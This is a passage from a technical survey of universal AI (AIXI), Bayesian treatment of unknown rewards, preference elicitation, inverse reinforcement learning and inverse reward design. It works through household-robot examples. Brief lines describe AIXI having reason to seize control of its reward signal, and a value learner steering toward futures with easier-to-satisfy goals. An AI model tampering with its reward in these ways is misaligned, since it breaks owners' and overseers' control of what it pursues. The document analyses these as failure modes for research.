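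A more damaging objection is that the prior depends on program length, which varies with the programming language, here a universal Turing machine. Any such machine can run another's programs with an interpreter of fixed length, but a 1,000-bit interpreter can change a program's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The traditional reply is that the choice of machine hardly matters because the interpreter's length is fixed. Enough data does eventually make up for the difference if the task is only prediction, but it may not if the agent chooses its own data.

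*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that for any computable policy, some choice of machine makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as the policy's expected future rewards don't get too close to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the resulting prior the *dogmatic prior*. Suppose a robot earns 0.2 per step by staying at the sink, and is 90% sure that if it ever opens a cupboard, all its later rewards will be 0. If that is wrong, opening the cupboard will earn it 1 per step. The expected reward from opening it is only 0.1 per step, so the robot stays at the sink forever and never finds out whether it was right, even though all its predictions come true and the error bound holds.

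The result also undermines claims that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Those claims use a score that averages an agent's rewards over all computable worlds, with the same weights that AIXI uses. *Bad Universal Priors* proves that changing the machine that sets the weights can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI is therefore optimal only relative to the machine someone chooses.

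One way to address this is to add exploration. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The robot at the sink would soon pick the hypothesis that cupboards are harmless and open one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that such additions can alleviate the problem. But with them, AIXI can no longer be said to explore exactly as much as is worthwhile, and testing a hypothesis is dangerous if the world contains traps. Veness and colleagues' argument that their agent approaches the best long-run average reward covers only worlds where no mistake is permanent.

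As another remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest training a predictor on as much varied real-world data as possible. The data would then determine which hypotheses count as simple.

The last objection is that AIXI takes its reward signal as given. It maximises the reward it receives, whatever produces it, so it has a reason to seize control of the signal if it can.

### Utility functions and worlds that end

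*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function u, which scores an entire history of actions and observations. The agent no longer needs to receive rewards from the world, and designers could in principle specify u directly.

Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better. But an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring u to be *continuous*, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. They prove that a best policy then exists.

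A second difficulty is that some programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing after a while, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, two possible percepts might have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned. With ordinary rewards, the usual approach in effect treats the missing 0.2 as the probability that the agent's world ends and it receives no more reward. A general utility function needs an explicit rule for this case.

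Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the usual approach with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the world ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ.

- Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.
- Always choosing action 2 is worth 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

The agent therefore chooses the safe policy, but this choice depends on where zero is on the reward scale. If every reward were 3 lower, the safe policy would be worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent would prefer the world to end. In a world that never ends, subtracting the same number from every reward would not change the agent's choice.

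Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what happens next and assuming the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives no further reward, and the result is the same as if the missing probability were a chance of death. In the perilous environment, however, the lowest possible reward is 1. The worst continuation therefore gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the risky policy is worth 4/3, more than the safe one.

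So the same predictions and rewards can lead to opposite choices, depending on how the agent treats the gap in its probabilities. Under the second reading, a program can approximate the values from below, but Wyeth and Hutter concede that this technical advantage doesn't justify assuming the worst. Their framework also accepts any continuous utility function, including a bad one, so it doesn't help a designer who can't write down what the owner wants.

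### Beliefs or learned memory?

Bayes-adaptive agents and AIXI keep explicit hypotheses and a probability for each. Many learning agents instead use a neural network that is trained to remember useful information and act on it. A *recurrent* network updates a fixed-length list of numbers after every observation. A *transformer* can draw on all the stored observations that fit within its input limit. A *learned world model* uses the same kind of memory to predict the next observation and reward, so an agent can use it to plan.

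MC-AIXI is an early example of planning with a learned model, but its memory is a fixed window of recent history. In the tiger problem, this window is 96 bits long, which covers fewer than nine steps. A robot with such a memory would forget a note it had read on the fridge after a short walk, while a recurrent network could in principle learn to remember it.

Learned memory can also take the place of an explicit belief. Suppose we train a network on thousands of coins, each with its own bias, to predict each coin's next toss from its earlier ones. If all biases are equally common, the predictions with the lowest average error (measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result) put the chance of heads at (*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2) after *a* tails and *b* heads. This is the counting rule from the gripper example. A network that learns to predict this well has to store something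 equivalent to the counts, without being programmed to.

Researchers call this *amortised* Bayesian prediction, because the network does most of its computation during training and little when it is used. Genewein and colleagues argue that the method could in principle extend to AIXI's universal mixture. On this view, training a large language model on internet text roughly approximates that mixture, and adding search or planning would make the model more like AIXI. They describe the argument as incomplete, and leave open how far models trained with reinforcement learning come to plan implicitly. They also note that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning.

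An agent may not need to predict its observations. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIQI, a theoretical agent that uses its history to predict the return that will follow each action. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and AIQI rounds them down to one of M levels, so with M = 100 the rounding error is less than 0.01.

The experiments by Tao and colleagues give encouraging but limited evidence that learned memory works in practice. Learned memory doesn't need a list of states or a table of counts, so it can handle camera images, which MC-AIXI could not. But it has no guarantee like AIXI's error bound, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether a network has lost important information.

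The choice of training worlds matters as much as the choice of prior. A network trained only on tiger games with reliable growls will probably still open a door after two agreeing growls in a game where growls are less reliable, as would a planner with the wrong simulator. A Bayes-adaptive agent with a broad prior would notice that the growls disagree too often and listen for longer. A network could learn to do the same, but only if the growls varied in reliability across its training games.

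## Can an unknown reward be treated as one more hidden fact?

A Bayes-adaptive agent doesn't know the rules of its world, but it receives a reward after every step. The household robot's owner said "tidy up" and left, so the robot won't receive any reward to show whether putting the jigsaw away was right.

The method that handles unknown transition probabilities also handles an unknown reward. The designer lists the possible reward functions, labels each with a value of a *reward parameter* θ, and makes θ part of the hidden state.

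### Adding θ to the state

The enlarged problem has these parts:

- A state is a pair (s, θ), where s is the physical state.
- The actions are the same as before.
- The physical state changes with the usual probabilities T(s, a, s′), and θ never changes.
- The probability of an observation, O(s′, θ, a, o), may depend on θ as well as on the physical state.
- The reward for action a in state (s, θ) is R_θ(s, a).

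These are exactly the parts of a POMDP. The agent now has a known reward function that depends on a partly hidden state, so it can use any of the earlier planners. If it can see s, it needs a belief only about θ, and Bayes' rule gives

b′(θ) = O(s′, θ, a, o) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ O(s′, θ′, a, o) b(θ′)

The parameter θ can stand for anything that determines the reward. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming task where θ is the set of tests the finished code should pass. In the paper's own experiments, an assistant helps a player build a house in a Minecraft-like game. There, θ is the complete plan of the house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans.

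Observations that depend on θ usually come from a person who knows it. To learn from these observations, the agent must assume what that person would say or do for each value of θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explicitly includes such an assumption in its claim that, given a particular rule for how the person acts, a robot's belief about the person's goal sums up everything useful in the history.

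### When the average reward is enough

Suppose the owner is out of reach, left no notes, and nothing in the house gives any hint about the jigsaw. The robot should then plan as if the average reward function were the true one:

R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ P(θ) R_θ(s, a)

The proof takes a few lines. Pick any policy π, and let dₜ(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. A policy can respond only to the history. If nothing in the history depends on θ, and θ is independent of the starting state, then dₜ is the same for every θ. The expected return when θ is the true parameter is

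J(π, θ) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ dₜ(s, a) R_θ(s, a)

Averaging over θ and changing the order of the sums gives

Σ_θ P(θ) J(π, θ) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ dₜ(s, a) R̄(s, a)

The right-hand side is the expected return of π when the reward function is R̄. Every policy therefore has the same expected return in both problems, so the same policy is best in both.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proves this for an agent that has finished watching an expert and has to act on what it learned. The paper adds that planning for the average reward also minimises the expected loss compared with the policy that is best for the true reward. The equivalent rule for one-off decisions is older, and *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) already called it well known.

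Doubt about the reward doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. A robot unsure about θ behaves exactly like one certain of the average reward, R̄. It may still choose a compromise. Suppose its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the right drink earns 10, the wrong one earns 0 and water earns 6 either way. The robot should bring water, which averages 6 while tea and coffee each average 5, even though water isn't the best choice under either candidate reward.

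Uncertainty about the reward has a further effect only if the agent can still get evidence about it. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the agent learns nothing about the reward until a certain time, when it learns the true reward function. Until then, its best policy balances average reward against staying able to do well under whichever reward function turns out to be true.

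For example, suppose the robot is 90% sure that its owner wants the jigsaw put away. Breaking it up earns 10 if the robot is right and loses 40 if it is wrong, so breaking it up now is worth 5 on average. If the owner will never say what they want, the robot should go ahead. If the owner will say tonight, waiting is worth 9 on average before any discount for the delay, so the robot should wait unless a reward tonight counts for less than 5/9 of a reward now.

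### Asking about the desk

The robot can often ask instead of waiting. Suppose its owner's desk is covered in papers. The robot earns 10 for clearing the desk if the owner wants it cleared (probability 0.7) and loses 40 if not. Doing nothing earns 0. The robot can also phone the owner first, but it loses 1 for the interruption.

- Clearing at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5.
- Asking, and then clearing only if the answer is yes, is worth −1 + 0.7 × 10 = 6.
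- If the answer is right only 90% of the time, asking is worth −1 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 40 = 4.1.

A single question is worth asking as long as the answer is right more than about 68% of the time.

This is much like the tiger problem, with the owner's answers in place of growls. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the robot should keep asking until yes or no leads by two, a strategy worth 4.33. In practice, an owner who misunderstood the question once will probably misunderstand it again, so the second answer adds less information than in this calculation.

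It also matters that the robot treats θ as a fact that its own choices can't change. Suppose it could phone the owner's son, who says yes to everything. He would say yes whether or not the owner wants the desk cleared, so the robot's belief would stay at 0.7 and clearing the desk would still not be worth the risk. A robot that took its goal to be whatever the last person said would phone the son and clear the desk.

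The same care applies to the value learner that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, this agent scores each possible future with the utility functions it would consider likely if that future happened. If its beliefs don't follow Bayes' rule, it can raise its score by steering towards futures in which it would believe in utility functions that are easier to satisfy.

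### Rules that do without probabilities

All these calculations used the figure of 0.7, but the robot may have no idea how likely its owner is to want the desk cleared. It could then use *maximin*, which means choosing the action with the best worst-case result. Or it could use *minimax regret*, which means choosing the action that minimizes the most it could lose compared with the best action for the true reward.

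| Action | Result if wanted | Result if not wanted | Average | Worst result | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear at once | 10 | −40 | −5 | −40 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask first | 9 | −1 | 6 | −1 | 1 |

A maximin robot does nothing. It would never ask, however small the penalty for the phone call, because in the worst case the owner says no and the call gains nothing. A minimax-regret robot asks, which seems much more sensible here. But it would also ask if it were 99.9% sure that the owner wanted the desk cleared, even though clearing at once would then be worth 9.95 and asking only 8.99.

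In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule between optimism and pessimism, which scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that he meant it for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. If the weight on the best result is below 0.1, the robot does nothing. Between 0.1 and 0.975 it asks, and above 0.975 it clears the desk at once. Someone still has to choose the weight, which in this example plays the same role in the calculation as the missing probability.

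### Choosing questions by regret

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied minimax regret to whole policies. They start with a set 𝓡 of reward functions that fit what the user has said so far, and define the worst-case regret of a policy π as

MR(π) = max over R in 𝓡 of [ max_π′ V(π′, R) − V(π, R) ]

where V(π, R) is the expected return of π under R. Their program finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. If that regret is δ, no other policy can beat this one by more than δ under any reward function in the set.

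The program then asks questions to shrink the set. Each question has the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b is the middle of the range still possible. The program asks about state and action pairs whose rewards have a wide range, giving priority to pairs that come up often under either its current policy or the policy that would do best in the worst case.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 5 actions, which gives 50 unknown rewards. The worst-case regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions were mainly needed to prove it.

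At the end, the ranges for the user's rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. A rival strategy that always asked about the widest range cut this to 15.6%, but it reduced regret more slowly because its questions were less useful for deciding what to do.

A second test, which involved sharing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. The program asked about 12% of them before regret fell almost to zero, while a version that used maximin asked about 68% and had worse results.

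In these tests, though, another program used a known reward function to answer every question correctly. People find such questions hard. Regan and Boutilier point out that users struggle to put numbers on their preferences and tend to confuse a state's immediate reward with the value of what it leads to.

Minimax regret also takes a lot of computation, and finding it exactly is NP-hard. Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* saves time by considering only policies that are optimal for at least one reward function in the set. The geometry is the same as for alpha vectors, with reward functions in place of beliefs.

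There are usually too many of these policies to keep them all. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011) describes a program that keeps a small selection, drops policies that the user's answers rule out, and adds better ones while it waits for the next answer. Regan and Boutilier tested it on a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The system must weigh finishing the task against delays, intrusive prompts and calls to a caregiver, and the model had 12 unknown reward parameters. The program found the optimal policy after about 60 questions. With a fixed selection of policies, regret stopped falling at about 18% of its original level.

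### Planning a series of questions

Regan and Boutilier's program chooses each question without planning the ones after it. Chajewska and colleagues had used a similar approach with probabilities, asking whichever question had the highest value of information on its own. As in the tiger problem, this approach fails when no single answer would change the decision.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) avoids the failure by treating the whole interview as a POMDP. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The system can ask a question, which incurs a penalty and may get a wrong answer, or make a final decision, which ends the interview.

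Boutilier demonstrates the difference with seven outcomes, six of which form a circle. The user assigns utilities between 0.9 and 1 to two neighbouring outcomes in the circle and at most 0.1 to the other four, but the system doesn't know which two. Six of the possible decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. The seventh decision always leads to the seventh outcome, a safe one with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

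With no information, the safe decision is worth 0.75 on average and each of the others 0.35. Suppose the system asks about one outcome and learns that the user likes it. Two pairs are still possible, and the best gamble is worth 0.725, which is less than 0.75. A system that plans only one question ahead therefore asks nothing and takes the safe decision. But three correct answers are always enough to identify the pair, and the matching gamble is then worth 0.95. Each question subtracts 0.02, so asking three leaves 0.89, which is well above the 0.75 from the safe decision.

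Boutilier's solver had to approximate the value of every question with a simple quadratic formula. For a problem with four outcomes, computing the approximation took more than three hours on a 2002 machine and left an average error of about 2.5%. Choosing each question then took only hundredths of a second. The system often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions because the formula overestimated the questions' value.

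Six years later, *The permutable fast solutions to POMDPs for preference elicitation* (2008) reported that realistic problems of this kind could still take hours or days to solve, if a program could solve them at all. Laidlaw and colleagues' building game is far larger, and their planner handles it by combining tree search with a neural network that predicts rewards and the player's actions.

### Where does the prior come from?

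Treating the reward as a hidden fact requires a prior probability for each candidate reward, which can come from data about other people. For decisions about prenatal tests, Chajewska and colleagues proposed estimating the prior from databases of patients' utilities that medical centres had already collected. This prior describes the population, and a patient's answers to questions then adapt it to that patient. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly take their building plans from a collection of houses, and test the assistant on houses it didn't see in training.

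Designers can also build what they know about the task into the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably don't matter. For an adventure game, they built one in which states that differ in a single detail tend to have similar rewards. In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) found that more elaborate priors did no better than a flat one in preliminary tests, possibly because they made the optimisation harder.

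How much the prior matters depends on what the agent can still learn. If the robot can ask about the desk and trust the answer, asking is the best action for any prior probability between 0.1 and 0.975, so a rough estimate is enough. If it can't ask, the best action depends on whether the probability is above 0.8.

### What if the true reward isn't on the list?

Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that the owner wants the whole desk cleared or wants it left alone. In fact, 60% of owners want everything cleared, 30% want nothing touched, and 10% want the mugs removed but would be furious if the papers were moved. An owner in the last group also says yes to "Should I clear the desk?", and the robot then clears everything and loses 40. It expects 6 from asking but gets an average of −1 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 1.

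If the owner says yes, a robot with the third possibility on its list would ask a second question about the papers, for an expected reward of at least 4.3. The first robot would see that question as a waste of the owner's time because its list omits the third possibility. Its error is this omission, not overconfidence about any candidate on the list, and it can't discover the error from its prior or its owner's answer.

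Minimax regret does not protect against a true reward function outside the candidate set, because its guarantee covers only the functions in the set. A larger set makes this omission less likely, and *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* allows any function of the state to be the reward. But with so many candidates, the agent may learn nothing about the reward in other states from evidence about one state, unless the prior connects them.

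Even a huge set of candidate rewards can leave out a goal that a person has. In Laidlaw and colleagues' game, any arrangement of blocks could be the goal, but the reward always measures how close the building is to that arrangement. If a player wants to lay the last few blocks personally, no value of θ can represent that goal. Asking the owner an open question, such as "What should I do with the desk?", could reveal a goal that the designer never thought of. The robot would then need some way to turn the answer into a new candidate reward.

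### How can rival reward functions share a scale?

Multiplying all the rewards in one reward function by the same positive number changes its average with other reward functions, even though it doesn't change which policies that function ranks highest. Suppose an unwanted clearing has a reward of −4 instead of −40. Clearing at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8, almost as good as asking, which is still worth 6. If the owner's answers are right only 90% of the time, asking is worth only 5.18, and the robot should clear the desk without asking.

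An owner who wants the desk left alone prefers doing nothing to clearing it whether the penalty is 40 or 4, so we can't tell from that preference which penalty is right. Boutilier (2003) points out more generally that decisions based on averages over utility functions depend on exactly how each function is written, and examines when such averages make sense.

One reply is to fix the ends of the scale. Chajewska and colleagues give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, and place the others between them by offering gambles. For example, they would ask a patient whether to take a pill that cures an illness with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. This works well for comparing outcomes for one person, but it assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally under every candidate reward. If the robot can't ask and rescales both candidates, clearing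 the desk is worth 0.7 and doing nothing 0.3. It clears the desk even though a mistake is four times as bad as a success is good, because the rescaling removes that difference.

A better reply, where possible, is to measure rewards in units of something that matters equally whatever the owner wants. If one phone call always carries a penalty of 1, a penalty of 40 for losing the papers means that the owner would put up with 40 calls to save them. Boutilier's 2002 paper similarly suggests money as a substitute for utility. Assuming that the unit matters equally is reasonable for one owner with two possible wishes, but much less so for a prior that comes from many people, since a pound or a phone call matters more to some of them than to others.

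Decision rules that don't use probabilities don't solve the problem. When the penalty falls from 40 to 4, the worst regret for clearing at once also falls from 40 to 4, and clearing now looks better than doing nothing. Maximin is even more fragile. Adding 100 to every result in the case where the owner wants the desk left alone doesn't change that owner's preferences. But the worst results become 10 for clearing, 0 for doing nothing and 9 for asking, so the maximin robot now clears the desk.

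The scale matters most when no more evidence will arrive. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* looks for a rule for this case that would combine rival utility functions and their probabilities into one utility function. A robot that can ask its owner and trust the answer should ask whenever the loss from an unwanted clearing is more than about 3.3, so it should ask at both 4 and 40. If it can't ask, it should clear the desk at 4 and leave it alone at 40, but it will never see evidence of which number is right.

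## What can behaviour and feedback reveal about the reward?

When the robot phones its owner about the desk, it only needs to know how often the answers are right. Most evidence about what people want is less direct. The owner might tidy the kitchen while the robot watches, choose between two photographs of a tidied shelf, or push the robot's arm away from a vase. To learn from any of these, the robot needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person acts given what they want and see. The model gives a likelihood, the probability of the person's action for each value of θ, and the robot can then apply Bayes' rule.

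### People as noisy choosers

The usual model is *Boltzmann-rational*: it assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to cover many kinds of evidence with one formula:

P(c | θ) = exp(β G_θ(c)) / Σ_c′ exp(β G_θ(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, c′ runs over all the options, and G_θ(c) is the return, under reward parameter θ, of the course of events that c stands for. β measures how consistently the person chooses options with higher returns. If one of two options has a return 2 higher than the other, the person picks the higher-return option half the time at β = 0, 88% of the time at β = 1, and almost always at β = 5.

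To use the formula, a designer has to decide what the person was choosing from and what each option stands for.

| Evidence | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | That course of events |
| Comparison | The two courses of events on offer | That course of events |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent by that push |
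| Off switch | Switching the robot off or leaving it alone | Stopping now, or carrying on as planned |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
| Written reward function | Every reward function the designer could have written | What the robot would do in training with that reward |

Jeon and colleagues justify using this formula for people's choices by showing that it assumes the least about someone whose choices fall short of the best by a given amount on average. Economists reached the same formula from a different assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that in economists' models, people choose the best option every time, but their choices look random to an observer who can't see everything they take into account.

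### Demonstrations

Learning a reward function from demonstrations is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell gave an early method in 2000, which Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, describe in detail. It assumes that the demonstrator's policy π is optimal, so the reward must satisfy

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

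where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a once and then following π. A reward of 0 everywhere always passes this test, because every policy is then equally good, and infinitely many other rewards pass it too. Ng and Russell chose the one that made the demonstrator's actions beat the alternatives by the largest total margin, with a penalty for rewards that had many non-zero entries.

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng avoided having to identify the true reward by looking for a good policy instead. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as time spent on grass, a policy that matches the demonstrator's average features earns the same return, whatever the weights are.

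Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method keeps a probability for each candidate reward and allows for mistakes. Its likelihood multiplies the Boltzmann formula over the steps of the demonstration:

P(demonstration | θ) = Πₜ [ exp(β Q_θ(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σₐ exp(β Q_θ(sₜ, a)) ]

Here Q_θ is the return from taking an action and then following the best policy for θ. The *maximum-entropy* method of Ziebart and others (2008) finds the most random behaviour that matches the demonstrator's average features. When actions have predictable effects, this makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its return.

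Suppose a robot sees its owner walk around a rug, which takes six steps, when walking across it would take four. Each step has a penalty of 1, and crossing the rug adds a penalty of 5 if the owner minds stepping on it. If these are the only two routes and β = 1, the owner walks around 95% of the time if the rug matters and 12% of the time if it doesn't. One demonstration therefore raises the robot's belief that the rug matters from 50% to 89%.

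Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method. Google researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps, and their route recommendations improved by 16 to 24% on a measure of global route quality.

Most of these methods require the transition probabilities, which describe how the world responds to actions, because they have to work out what the demonstrator could have achieved. Tossou and Dimitrakakis instead estimate the values directly from the demonstrations. Their programs beat most of the other methods they tested, although some of those methods were given the transition probabilities.

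### Comparisons and corrections

With only two options, the general formula becomes a logistic curve. If ξ₁ and ξ₂ are two courses of events, then

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [G_θ(ξ₁) − G_θ(ξ₂)]))

Developers use this formula to train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People pick the answer they prefer from each pair, a neural network learns a reward that makes their choices likely, and the language model then learns to produce answers with a high reward.

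A comparison usually rules out fewer rewards than a demonstration. If the owner prefers a path around the rug to one across it, and both lead to the sofa, the robot learns nothing about whether the owner wants to reach the sofa. A demonstration of the path around the rug does give evidence of this, because the owner also passed up every path that never reaches the sofa. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Their program chose the kind of feedback predicted to reduce uncertainty most.

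A correction is harder to interpret because a push on the arm at one moment doesn't specify a whole path. If ξ_R is the robot's planned path and Δq is the push, the usual method takes the push to mean the path ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq, where the matrix A⁻¹ spreads the change smoothly over the moments before and after. The likelihood is

P(Δq | θ) = exp(β G_θ(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq)) / Σ exp(β G_θ(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq′))

where the sum covers every push Δq′ that the owner could have given. A push away from a vase is therefore evidence about vases in general and not only about this one movement.

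Considering what else a person could have said also prevents some overly literal readings. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but an owner who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The state of a house is also evidence of what people want. If a carpet on the shortest route to the door shows no wear, people have probably been avoiding it.

If several pieces of evidence are independent given θ, the robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. For example, an owner who hits the off switch probably saw something worse than one who nudges the robot's arm.

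### The designer's own reward

The reward function a designer writes is also evidence about the intended reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. This reward, called the *proxy*, probably works in those situations but may fail elsewhere.

In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so she doesn't think to penalise lava. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

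Their method, *inverse reward design*, treats the proxy as a choice that was good for training:

P(proxy | θ) ∝ exp(β × average G_θ of the robot's behaviour in training with that proxy)

On maps without lava, the robot behaves the same way whether or not lava carries a penalty. Alice's proxy is therefore strong evidence about grass but leaves the robot's belief about lava at its prior.

That alone doesn't keep the robot safe. Suppose it thinks that crossing the lava is worth −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, and that the shortcut saves 4. The shortcut is then worth 4 on average, so a robot that maximises its expected return drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst reward among samples from its belief. The worst case for the shortcut is −10 + 4 = −6, so the robot goes around.

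When a robot plans for the worst case, adding a constant to one candidate reward can change its decision, as with maximin in the desk example. So the researchers had to give all the candidates a common reference point. In a preliminary comparison, the best one was the robot's average behaviour in training, with its value set to 0 under every candidate.

The tests used simulated maps with 5% lava. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell, and the proxy came from 1,000 examples of each familiar terrain. The robot still learned to avoid lava. All the methods did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that could label cells only as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

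The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer about things it hasn't seen before. Their experiments also used simulated designers. Real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly, which the researchers' model doesn't allow for.

### Searching and wanting

Suppose an owner opens three cupboards before taking out a glass. A robot that assumes the owner knew where the glasses were may conclude that opening cupboards is rewarding. When it fetches a glass itself, it will open all three, even though it knows which one holds the glasses.

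The tiger problem shows how much this error can distort the inferred reward. An expert listens twice, hears two growls from the left, opens the right-hand door and finds the treasure. An observer who assumes that the expert acted optimally and could see the tiger must explain why the expert listened when the treasure was available, and then why the expert stopped listening. Both choices are optimal only if listening and finding the treasure are worth exactly the same. A robot that learned this reward would listen forever, since listening would be worth as much as the treasure and carry no risk.

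To avoid the mistake, the observer has to judge each action by what the person believed at the time:

P(a | b, θ) = exp(β Q_θ(b, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q_θ(b, a′))

where b is the person's belief about the state. The same correction applies to people who compare two courses of events but see only part of each.

Choi and Kim extended inverse reinforcement learning to POMDPs. Their methods assume that the expert acts optimally. In one set of tests, the program had the expert's complete policy, written as a small flowchart of actions and observations. It searched for a reward under which changing one step of the flowchart would never help.

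One test, Heaven/Hell, closely resembles the cupboards. The agent must choose between two places without knowing which is heaven (worth 1) and which is hell (worth −1), but a priest in a side corridor can tell it which is which. The expert always visits the priest first. A simple check would have to compare the expert's policy with about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ alternatives. Choi and Kim used a theorem from POMDP planning to reduce that number to 3,260, and the program took about six seconds. The reward it found contained no penalty for hell, but still led to a policy as good as the expert's.

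The program also matched the expert in the tiger problem and two small mazes. The table shows the reward it found for the tiger problem, adjusted without changing the best policy, and a third reward that Choi and Kim made up for comparison.

| Reward function | Listening | Treasure | Tiger | Numerical distance from the true reward | True return of its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | 10 | −100 | 0 | 1.93 |
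| Learned | −1 | 5.68 | −100 | 6.10 | 1.93 |
| Made up | 3.05 | 10 | −100 | 5.73 | 1.02 |

The made-up reward is numerically closer to the truth but leads to worse decisions. The learned reward works well here but might not in a different game. For example, if growls indicated the correct side only 77% of the time and the agent had one action left after hearing two from the same side, the best action would be to open a door under the true reward but to listen under the learned one.

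In RockSample, a small version of the rover problem, the learned reward led to a return 13.42 below the expert's 21.11. Yet the expert's policy was also optimal for the learned reward, so that reward explained the expert's behaviour perfectly but was a poor guide to what the expert was trying to achieve.

In a second set of tests, the program was given 2,000 of the expert's runs instead of the expert's policy. When Choi and Kim supplied a list of features that might matter, the two best methods matched the expert on the four easier problems and came within about 1.1 of the expert's return in RockSample. With 1,024 features to choose from, they scored 17.83 and 19.05, and a third method scored −26.42. Solving POMDPs for candidate rewards took most of the running time, which was several hours for RockSample.

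These tests also assumed that the program knew everything the expert had observed, but an observer at home often wouldn't know whether the owner had already looked in a cupboard. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) considers experts who see more than the learner does. It reduces the learner's disadvantage by giving it part of the task in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "reach the target and come home without leaving the road". The learner must find a reward, along with a policy that resembles the expert's behaviour and follows the rule with at least a chosen probability.

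Djeumou and colleagues report that their method handles POMDPs with tens of thousands of states, compared with tens in most earlier work. In tests that included a simulated wheeled robot, adding the rules led to better policies, and the advantage grew as the number of demonstrations fell. But a person had to supply the rules, so the improvement doesn't show that the demonstrations themselves reveal more about the reward.

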